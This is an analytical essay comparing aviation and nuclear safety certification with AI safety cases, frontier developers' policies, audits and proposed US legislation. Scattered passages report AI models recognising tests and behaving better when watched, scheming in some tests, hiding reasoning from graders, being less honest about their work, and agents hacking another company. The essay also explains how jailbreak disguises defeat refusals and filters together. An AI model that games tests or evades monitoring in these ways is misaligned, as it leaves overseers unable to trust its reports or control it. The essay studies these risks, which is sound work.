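Nuclear engineers have much less operating experience to learn from. Jets flew 78 million hours in 2025, and at that rate they take a little over two years to log as many hours as power reactors have in their entire history. Reactor designs also vary so much that some experts think it impossible to assign a risk to a particular plant, according to *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*. In *Disowning Fukushima* (2013), Downer writes that people accept that an airliner will occasionally crash, but nobody expects any nuclear plant to melt down. Nuclear engineers are therefore supposed to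 get the design right without the kind of failures that aircraft engineers learned from.

Nuclear engineers can also learn from smaller failures, but these mostly help them make individual parts more reliable. Pumps break and reactors shut down unexpectedly far more often than fuel melts, and these smaller events have taught operators a lot. Downer himself, in a review of a book on aviation's close calls, suggests that reactor control rooms could make better use of their own. But such events rarely show how a plant copes when an earthquake or flood disables many parts at once.

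Airliners have also changed more than Downer's account suggests. Airbus calculates that jets with fly-by-wire controls, which airlines began using in 1988, have had 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights over the past ten years, compared with 0.14 for the previous generation. However, Airbus aircraft make 79% of the newer group's flights, and Airbus puts the 737 MAX in the older group. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that older aircraft often carry cargo, so the two groups may also be used differently. The comparison is weak evidence that the new controls caused the improvement, but it shows that a major design change need not make airliners more dangerous.

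I think Downer's argument is strongest against the very low accident frequencies claimed for new designs. A few decades of running 400 reactors can roughly test the NRC's benchmark, but not a claim like the AP1000's.

### What deserves the credit

Airbus attributes the fall in accidents to regulation, safety culture, training and technology, and doesn't try to divide the credit, which would be hard. Between the second and third generations of jets, the rate of fatal crashes in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground or water fell by 87%, helped by better displays and terrain warnings. A terrain warning can save an aircraft only if investigators recognise the pattern in earlier crashes, engineers build a device that works, and pilots learn to obey it. A regulator may also have to force reluctant airlines to buy it. Removing any one of these steps might lose most of the benefit,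 so it makes little sense to assign regulation a percentage of the credit.

Boeing's regional figures show that accident rates depend heavily on things other than design. From 2016 to 2025, airlines based in western and central Africa had about 23 accidents per million departures, while those in North and Central America and the Caribbean had 1.1. Airlines in both regions fly many of the same certified types, so most of the difference must come from factors such as maintenance, airports, training, local oversight and aircraft age. The African figure is based on only 12 accidents, none of them fatal, so the exact ratio is unreliable. Design approval may still matter a great deal, since passengers in both regions benefit from it.

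Even without certification, airlines and manufacturers would have reasons to avoid crashes. After a crash, an airline can lose customers, a manufacturer can lose orders, and both may face lawsuits. But neither these incentives nor certification stopped Boeing from building the original MAX. No country has a large airline industry without certification, so we can't measure what self-interest and liability would achieve alone.

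### Learning only from disasters

Investigators study approvals most closely after a disaster, which makes it hard to know which flaws matter. Suppose inquiries find an untested assumption in 90% of the approvals that preceded a disaster. Such an assumption is a poor warning sign if reviewers would also find one in 80% of approvals of products that never failed, but a very good one if they would find one in only 10%. The inquiries into the MAX found heavy delegation, for example, but many approvals that nobody has had reason to regret also involved heavy delegation.

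The successes of certification are even harder to see. If an engineer drops a dangerous idea because she expects the FAA to reject it, no accident happens and nobody counts the lives saved. A regulator that companies take seriously could therefore look useless in the statistics.

Reports of close calls help with both problems because they cover flights that ended safely, though somebody has to notice the danger and report it. Boeing says it is spending more to study flights on which nothing went wrong. Regulators could go further by re-examining a few randomly chosen old approvals each year as thoroughly as they would after a crash. They would learn whether mistakes like those in the MAX's approval are rare or common, and might find a dangerous design before it killed anyone.

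## Making a safety case for a frontier AI model

Frontier AI developers can't point to decades of safe operation, and there is no accepted way to calculate how often a model will cause a disaster. Since 2024, some developers have turned to safety cases, which at least require them to set out their evidence and explain why they think it is enough.

### How safety cases entered AI

In September 2023 several AI companies began to publish policies on how they would test their models for severe risks and guard against them. Sixteen companies promised to publish such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. These policies mostly relied on thresholds. For example, a developer might promise to add safeguards once a model could help somebody make a weapon. The developer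 would then need a way to show that the safeguards were good enough.

Two papers proposed safety cases for AI in 2024. Joshua Clymer and his co-authors pointed out that six British industries already used the method, and wanted AI developers to argue that a system was unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al.) says developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Britain's AI Security Institute took up the idea the same year, and its researchers have since sketched specific arguments, such as one that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks.

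Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) describes what a complete safety case might look like. Such a case could easily run to hundreds of pages and would ideally end with an upper limit on the probability that training or deploying the model causes a catastrophe. Anthropic did not claim to have written a complete case, and thought a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably infeasible.

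*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both included safety cases in their safety policies. At Google DeepMind, a model that reaches an alert threshold triggers a response plan, which internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve (*All the lab's AI safety plans*, 2025). OpenAI split the work between a Capabilities Report, which assesses whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and a Safeguards Report, which covers the design and testing of the protections (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*, 2025). An internal advisory group reads both reports and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees their decision (*Preparedness Framework*).

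These documents contain much of what a safety case needs. The biggest difference from aviation or nuclear power is that the company writing the argument also decides whether to accept it.

### OpenAI's plans for training and deployment

OpenAI tightened its procedures in 2026 after AI agents it was testing hacked another company. In August it put its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards and gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

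On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wants developers to complete structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. By contrast, an engineer who fits a slightly larger pump can usually predict how it will fail.

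*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist Bu Shuqing, describes OpenAI's safety-case procedure for training runs. The team that wants to train the model writes a case explaining how training will avoid rewarding bad behaviour and how the company will contain and monitor the model. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the result, and any of them can veto the run. If a new problem might invalidate the case, OpenAI should be ready to pause every affected run.

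The dissenting report is probably the best part of this. It gives a named person the job of finding out why the system might be dangerous, which Nancy Leveson thought ordinary safety cases lacked. But the dissenter still works for OpenAI and has to be willing to annoy colleagues.

Within about a week of publishing the guidelines, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (2026), that their dismissal was making former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that they had broken clear rules on sensitive information, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Even if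 OpenAI had good grounds, an employee who doesn't know exactly why the researchers were dismissed may write a milder dissent.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned at about the same time and argued that the underlying problem was the companies' culture rather than particular rules (Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). Haddon-Cave reached a similar view of the Ministry of Defence after the Nimrod accident.

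The Indian Express noted that the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced. It set out three stages: research, use by the company's staff, and release to others. A model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage. This resembles the hold points in a British nuclear licence, except that OpenAI itself decides when a model can move on.

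The safeguards also change between stages. During research, when OpenAI is less sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolating and monitoring it. After release, it relies more on the model's good behaviour and on controls in the surrounding software. A safety case for one stage is weak support for the next, because a model that was safe without an internet connection may not be safe with one. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, said that the September plans would be a great advance if OpenAI fully implemented them, but that he didn't know whether they would be enough.

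### One claim from rules to service

To defend the claim "this model does not materially help a novice make a biological weapon" the way an aircraft manufacturer defends a design, a developer would take the following five steps.

#### The rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines the claim fairly precisely. A model reaches the second of three tiers of biological and chemical risk if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat. The framework defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and its baseline for comparison is a person with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

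The fixed date is a good idea. If a developer compared each model only with the one before, and each raised a novice's chance of success by 50%, the developer could call every increase modest. After six models, the chance would be about 11 times as high. The FAA has to consider earlier changes to an aircraft together with the latest one for much the same reason.

However, OpenAI both wrote this definition and interprets it. An aircraft manufacturer also proposes its own certification basis, but FAA staff must agree to it. The tiers also leave a gap. The second covers novices and known threats, while the third covers systems that can do the whole job without human help and experts who develop new threats. A model that greatly helped an expert make a known weapon wouldn't clearly belong in either. The tsunami estimate that TEPCO adopted for Fukushima had a similar gap.

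#### The hazard grade

OpenAI's framework covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Clymer and his co-authors set the threshold at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. An attack that killed 500 people would meet OpenAI's threshold but might not meet theirs.

Neither definition limits how often such an event may happen. OpenAI says it estimates both severity and probability for biological risks, but its tiers describe what a model can do and have no equivalent of the aviation limit of one in a billion flight hours. Without a limit, "materially" is hard to interpret. Suppose 1,000 novices seriously try to make a weapon each year, and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% a year. If a model raises each novice's chance to one in 10,000, almost all of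 them still fail, but the yearly chance of at least one success rises to nearly 10%.

Feakins and colleagues also raise the problem that human extinction may look like an infinite harm, which would make even a tiny chance of a model causing it an infinite risk. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem by letting a developer stop reducing the risk at some point. But no cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite benefit, so ALARP can help only after somebody has put a finite value on the harm.

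The closest failure in aviation is Boeing's grading of MCAS, which assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. An AI developer's grading of its model depends just as heavily on an assumption about people, for example that a novice will give up after a first experiment fails. That assumption may no longer hold if the novice can show the model a photograph of the failed experiment and ask what went wrong.

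#### The evidence

Before release, OpenAI tests a model on proxies for dangerous ability, using scores set in advance that suggest the model may have reached the next tier. It also consults outside experts, tests whether the safeguards can be broken, and has third parties run some expensive tests. It treats the abilities a model shows in one round of testing as a minimum, because users may later find ways to get more out of it.

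That is sensible, but it makes the novice claim harder to support. A high score is decent evidence that a model knows something dangerous, but a low score may only mean that the testers prompted it badly. OpenAI partly makes up for this by sometimes treating a model as having crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence, when it can't rule that out, which rightly puts the burden of proof on showing that the model is below the threshold.

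The most direct evidence would come from a trial in which some novices use the model, others use only older tools, and both groups attempt harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty. It could detect a large effect, but to be 95% confident that novices with the model succeed less than once in 10,000 attempts, the researchers would need about 30,000 attempts without a success.

They could instead divide the work into stages, as engineers do with a fault tree. If one novice in ten completes each of four stages, multiplying the rates gives one in 10,000. But if the same talented tenth of the novices complete every stage, the true figure is one in ten, which is 1,000 times higher.

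Proxy tests can also mislead, as the nail test on the Boeing 787's battery did. An AI model tested by itself on examination questions may behave differently when it has a search engine and a patient user in a long conversation.

#### The argument

OpenAI promises to document why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable. The table gives a simplified argument for the novice claim, with a reason to doubt each part.

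| Supporting claim | Evidence | Why it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks knowledge that a novice needs | Low scores on questions about laboratory work | The model does better with other tools, or deliberately does badly |
| It refuses dangerous requests | It refused thousands of test requests | Attackers disguise requests in ways the testers didn't try |
| A separate filter blocks dangerous answers | The filter caught most of them in tests | The disguise that fools the model also fools the filter |
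| Staff find and ban dangerous users | They caught colleagues posing as attackers | A real attacker spreads the work over several accounts |

The first row gets weaker as models become more knowledgeable, so the case increasingly depends on the other three. If the model wrongly answers one dangerous request in 100 and the filter misses one dangerous answer in 100, the combined failure rate is one in 10,000 only when the two fail independently. An attacker who finds a disguise that defeats both will get through nearly every time. This is a common-cause failure, like the loss of both generators through their shared fuel tank, and attackers are actively looking for it.

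Some published safety case sketches omit the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise one that cites test results as direct support for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without explaining why those results are enough. The Military Aviation Authority found the same fault in its own industry's safety cases.

Their own biological example also has a gap. Developers can't completely remove dangerous information from the enormous amount of text used for training, so the example adds training on human feedback, and then training in which the model reasons about safety rules. The developer accepts that feedback training can make a model flatter its users, but the example leaves out the residual risk a reader would most want to know, which is how much risk of a weapon remains.

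#### Changes in service

OpenAI's justification for releasing a model must include foreseeable conditions that could invalidate it. For the novice claim, these could include somebody publishing a reliable way to defeat the model's refusals, or the company connecting the model to laboratory equipment. The company also monitors released models and investigates incidents.

There is no agreed rule about which changes to a model require a new safety case. A developer might retrain the model, give it a longer memory or loosen a filter that blocks legitimate biology questions, and consider each change too small to matter. Boeing made a similar mistake when it expanded MCAS in 2016. The danger can also grow when the developer changes nothing, because users share more effective prompts.

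### What does not carry over

Aviation and nuclear regulators have targets they can compare with a calculation or an accident record. AI developers sometimes have a failure rate but no target to compare it with. According to Feakins and colleagues, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, used a training method to cut "scheming", or covert pursuit of the wrong goals, from over 10% of tests to under 1%. If the tests represented ordinary use, a model that carried out a million tasks a day could still scheme on thousands of them, and nobody has agreed how many would be acceptable.

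Developers have no common measure of capability. In late 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses a capability threshold. They suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company's chief scientist accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. And a better perplexity score is only indirect evidence about whether a model can help a novice in a laboratory.

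Some models may recognise that they are being tested and refuse dangerous requests for that reason, whereas a battery behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. A model that would help with one in 100 real dangerous requests, but recognises 90% of tests and always refuses in those, would help in only one test in 1,000. The tests would understate the danger tenfold, and running more of them wouldn't correct the error. The four-second assumption about pilots had a similar flaw, because it came from test pilots who knew which fault was coming.

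OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognise tests, and setting levels at which this should block further progress. Evaluators can check for this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. To keep that reasoning informative, the guidelines would prevent automated graders from seeing it, according to the Indian Express. If graders punished suspicious thoughts, the model might learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. But Korbak and colleagues say frontier models are already becoming harder to monitor, and OpenAI's leaders agree that monitoring gets more difficult as capabilities grow. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that these leaders want the first shared threshold to focus on this problem. A safety case that depends on reading a model's reasoning may therefore get weaker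 with each new model.

A low failure rate gives less protection against deliberate misuse than against accidents. Unlike an earthquake, an attacker can search for weaknesses, trying thousands of wordings and telling others which one worked. If safeguards fail on one wording in 100,000, an ordinary user will probably never see a failure, but somebody who uses a program to try 100,000 different wordings has about a 63% chance of finding at least one. An AI developer therefore needs both a safety case and a security case for the same claim. Feakins and colleagues note that engineers have historically kept the two separate, and that extending the safety case method to security raises practical difficulties.

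New models also arrive too quickly for developers to learn much from a service record. When OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its predecessor had been out for less than a month. Astra did worse on tests of whether it behaved as people wanted, and was less honest about what it had done, so the predecessor's good behaviour would have been poor evidence about Astra's.

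The changed product rule is hard to apply to a model that has been trained further, because the rule relies on separating the areas a change affects from those it doesn't. Further training adjusts many of the same internal numbers that the model uses for everything, so training meant to improve how it writes code might also change how it answers questions about viruses. Until researchers can trace such effects, a developer should assume that further training affects the whole model.

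A nuclear plant has a fence, a known population nearby and an evacuation plan, but a person could use an AI model in one country to make a pathogen that spreads to 50 others. No local authority can judge the whole risk or plan for it. Every copy of a model also has the same flaws. Aircraft of the same type share design flaws too, but airlines receive a new type gradually, while a developer can release a model to millions of people in a day. If a flaw appears once in 10 million conversations and people have 100 million conversations with the model on its first day, it will appear about ten times before anyone has had a chance to investigate.

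### What does carry over

Many ordinary certification practices do not require a known failure rate. A developer can specify the exact version of the model, the users, the tools and the safeguards that a claim covers. It can also record its assumptions, keep a log of hazards, and ensure that the people looking for flaws gain nothing from an early release. In the first phase of a programme that began in November 2026, Apollo Research will assess claims such as "training did not incentivize subversion", according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Such a specific claim is useful because a single bad training task could disprove it.

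ALARP also works reasonably well for individual precautions, as long as somebody puts a finite value on the harm. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers. To leave out such monitoring, a developer would have to argue that the extra computing was grossly disproportionate to the harm the monitoring might prevent. That would be difficult if the model could help somebody kill thousands of people.

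Feakins and colleagues suggest borrowing safety integrity levels, which set stricter requirements for equipment that must reduce a greater risk. AI companies already have similar-looking tiers, but other industries base theirs on shared standards. Engineers have long had doubts about these levels, so the comparison needs some care.

AI developers have an easier job than Boeing in a few respects. Copies of a model are identical, so no customer will receive one with a defect the others lack, as happened when Boeing delivered a plane with four bolts missing, although a copy may run with different tools or filters. Developers can repeat many tests easily and keep complete records. If they run a model on their own computers, they can also withdraw it from everybody within hours, whereas grounding a fleet strands passengers. But a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that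 make it work, can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

### Whether the safety case comes too late

Feakins, Habli and Morgan think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but not enough of the method. They note that in aviation and nuclear power, engineers develop the case from the start of a project until the product leaves service. Much of the AI work focuses on the decision to release a finished model. A developer tests the model, finds no unacceptable behaviour and argues that it is safe. An aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

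The three researchers are at the University of York, a centre of safety-case research, so they may overrate the traditional method, and there is still little evidence that it prevents accidents. But their point about timing is strong, because some precautions are cheap only at the beginning. Suppose a developer could remove most of the detailed virology from its training text for $1 million. If it considers this only after the model is finished, it may have to spend $200 million training another. Like the operator who wants to keep a shared fuel tank, it will be tempted to argue that refusals and filters are good enough.

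The 2024 papers partly address this. Buhl and colleagues wanted developers to justify developing a system as well as deploying it, and briefly discussed the rest of its life. Clymer and colleagues focused on deployment, but said developers could adapt their framework to decide whether to continue training. OpenAI's September guidelines apply the idea at that earlier point. By the time reinforcement learning begins, however, the company has normally chosen most of the text that gave the model its knowledge and trained the model on it.

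One of the York researchers' objections seems too strict. They criticise a later paper by Hilton and colleagues for proposing a separate safety case for the first phase of training, because splitting the work could hide connections between the parts. But ONR expects a safety case at each stage of a nuclear plant's life, which helps inspectors stop a bad design before construction begins. Separate cases should do little harm if each one builds on the last and somebody checks that the earlier assumptions still hold.

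Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. According to the York researchers, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The York researchers reply that a proper safety case requires collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt is really criticising the AI version of safety cases.

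This answers only part of the objection, because starting earlier doesn't remove the confirmation bias that Leveson warned about. Greenblatt's approach also has a weakness, because a company's leaders can't tell from test results alone whether to release a model, and they may read into the results whatever they hoped to find. A developer could reduce both problems by having one team estimate the risk before another argues that it is acceptable. The first team would be free to report that the model is probably dangerous, and the second would then have to explain why the company should release it anyway.

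## Deciding who checks AI developers

A developer may have one team estimate a model's risk and another argue for its release, but it still employs both teams. By December 2026, companies and legislators had set up or proposed several kinds of outside check, but most of these checks still let the developer decide whether to release a model.

### What exists and what people have proposed

The last row of the table describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, as its sponsors introduced it in July 2026.

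| Arrangement | Who writes the standard | Who picks and pays the checker | What the checker may see | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The developer | The developer | Whatever the company shows its own staff | The developer |
| Embedded evaluators, as Anthropic plans them | Nobody yet | The developer invites them | About as much as the company's own risk teams | The developer |
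| Planned industry body | The body's member companies | The body would certify auditors, but who pays is unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| White House accord | Each company | Each company | Whatever the company allows | The developer |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, within legal requirements | The law requires no outside auditor | Published documents and reports to the state | The developer, though the state can fine it |
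| EU AI Act | EU law, with a voluntary code | The European Commission | Documents and the model itself | The Commission, after release |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, within federal minimum requirements | The developer, from a list of licensed verifiers | Unredacted records at any time | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency |

#### Voluntary checks

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside frontier AI companies. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic could publish their findings. The company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

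An evaluator who works on site may notice problems that never appear in a report, which is one reason the NRC keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants. But Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, expects evaluators to become friends with the staff and then find it hard to criticise them. The NRC limits how long an inspector stays at one plant. AI companies could set a similar limit for evaluators, though an evaluator who needs six months to learn how a company trains its models would have less time to use that knowledge.

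Embedded evaluators may also see an unusually cautious model. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, reported that models behaved differently depending on who seemed to be using them. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer employees of AI companies more carefully. Evaluators should therefore run some of their tests through ordinary customer accounts.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) named Anthropic and Google as its partners. The three companies plan to proceed without government oversight and hope to launch the body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents,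 and certify outside auditors, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

The companies are copying FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But a federal agency supervises FINRA and approves its rules, and a broker that deals with the public generally has to join. An AI developer that disliked the new body's standards could presumably leave. By late September there were no details of how the body would punish a member that broke its rules.

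Later that month six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and independent audits, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

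On 3 December the White House announced dates for some of the work (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They could therefore choose their auditors a month before settling what the auditors will check. This may do no harm if the auditors help write the standards, but a company could pick a lenient auditor and then write standards it was sure to meet.

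#### State and European laws

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while letting government bodies verify the companies' claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later laws.

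Publication makes it easier to catch a company breaking its promises, but it is less useful when the company promises little. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws, and Illinois's will also require outside audits.

The European Commission has stronger powers under the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents about a general-purpose model and test the model, or appoint independent experts to test it. It can also tell the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, and fine a developer that refuses. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model, so these powers resemble an airworthiness directive more than a type certificate.

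#### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It would cover any developer that uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Its duties would increase with the developer's size, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

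| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duty added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows it |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are good enough |

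The verifier counts a model as "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a weaker test than ALARP. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $100 billion and an expected catastrophic harm of $20 billion, and a $1 billion precaution would halve the harm. The model would pass the bill's test without the precaution. ALARP would require the precaution, because it would prevent $10 billion of expected harm, ten times its cost.

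A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or use inside the company.

The bill was in a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it when a new Congress meets in January 2027. The original version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan summarised a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand, but she hadn't released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

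*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would still need many Republican votes to do it.

### How far this resembles delegation

AI developers, like Boeing, know far more about their products than any government office does. Because of this gap, the FAA delegated many of its findings to Boeing's ODA unit, whose staff far outnumbered the FAA engineers supervising it. The FRONTIER Act's licensing office could face a similar imbalance. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the office's top post in one line of its definitions. That official would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing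 verifiers and the minimum requirements for developers' frameworks.

The most important difference is that the FAA delegates part of a power it already holds, so it can withdraw the delegation and do the work itself, as it did with Boeing's airworthiness certificates. AI developers don't need any American agency's approval to release a frontier model, so there is no such power to delegate or take back. If all of Anthropic's embedded evaluators resigned in protest, the company could still release the model.

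The burden of proof also differs. Boeing has to show that an aircraft is safe enough, while under the FRONTIER Act a developer could release a model unless the secretary found that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to justify an order blocking release if the developer asked for a hearing, and a final order would expire after 90 days without a fresh finding. The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months, and blocking a model for that long would take about seven consecutive orders.

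Boeing's unit members also have an easier job in one respect, because they apply detailed rules the FAA has built up over decades. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require an AI verifier to propose its own tests and measurements when it applied for a licence.

### What an audit can establish

An "independent audit" could mean a week of reading a company's reports or a year of direct access to its computer systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that outsiders know how much confidence to place in an audit.

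| Level | What the auditors do | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | A starting point for all frontier AI, equal to the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | See more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
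| AAL-3 | Take less for granted and examine the company's systems and processes more fully | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out any significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer reports that a model failed ten of 5,000 safety tests. In a low-level audit, auditors might repeat some of the tests and confirm the result. In a higher-level audit, they might search the developer's records and find another 2,000 tests, with 300 failures, that the developer left out of its report.

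The levels rate the audit rather than the model. Auditors could conclude from an AAL-4 audit that a model was extremely dangerous, and a company could truthfully advertise an AAL-1 audit of a model whose worst flaw the auditors had no way of seeing. Aviation's software levels depend instead on how much harm a failure could do. A legislator could combine the two ideas by requiring a higher AAL for a more dangerous model, but such a model may well arrive before anyone can perform an AAL-4 audit.

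Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true, because a change to a model can make an audit misleading within days. This would address one of the main weaknesses of paper approvals, though somebody would have to notice the change. The paper's contributors know the field well, but several work for organisations that assess AI models and would probably gain customers if governments made audits compulsory.

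### The dispute over private verifiers

Supporters of licensed private verifiers think governments are too slow to regulate AI directly. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for not fixing detailed technical standards in law. A verifier could change its tests when models changed, whereas a regulator such as the NRC can take years to write a rule. Private firms can also pay more than a government agency, which helps them compete with AI companies for the same experts.

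The nonprofit Fathom has promoted a voluntary version in which participating developers get some protection from lawsuits. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed a similar arrangement. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, hopes that independent verifiers can keep technical facts separate from political choices.

In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Keller Scholl compares these verifiers to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans. If an agency refused to give a package the top rating, the bank could go to a more lenient one. The government had certified the agencies, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival. Scholl expects AI verifiers to do the minimum that the government requires and compete on speed and price.

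The comparison is apt, and AI verifiers could face even more pressure. Only a handful of developers would count as very large under the FRONTIER Act, so a single client might provide a third of a verifier's income.

The bill does include some protections. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding sources, and congressional auditors would report every year on the verifiers' independence. A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a remedy that the developer failed to carry out. That exception gives verifiers a good reason to put their doubts in writing. But if bad approvals come to light only after rare disasters, a lenient verifier could prosper for many years.

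Scholl's argument doesn't show that a government agency would do better. Japan's nuclear regulator served the industry it oversaw, even though companies couldn't choose a different regulator.

### Opposition and the risk to smaller companies

Some opponents don't want compulsory oversight at all, while others want it only at the national level. In February 2026 the White House told a Utah legislator that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill then died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). AP reports that Trump sees AI as critical to global competition and the stock market.

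In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, thinks conflicting state laws would be especially expensive for small businesses. Schruers also wants legislators to define what an AI audit would measure before they require one. This is reasonable because an auditor without a standard can only report an opinion.

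Schruers's group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of the saving is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions and covers all state AI laws, so it is very weak evidence against auditing a few frontier developers.

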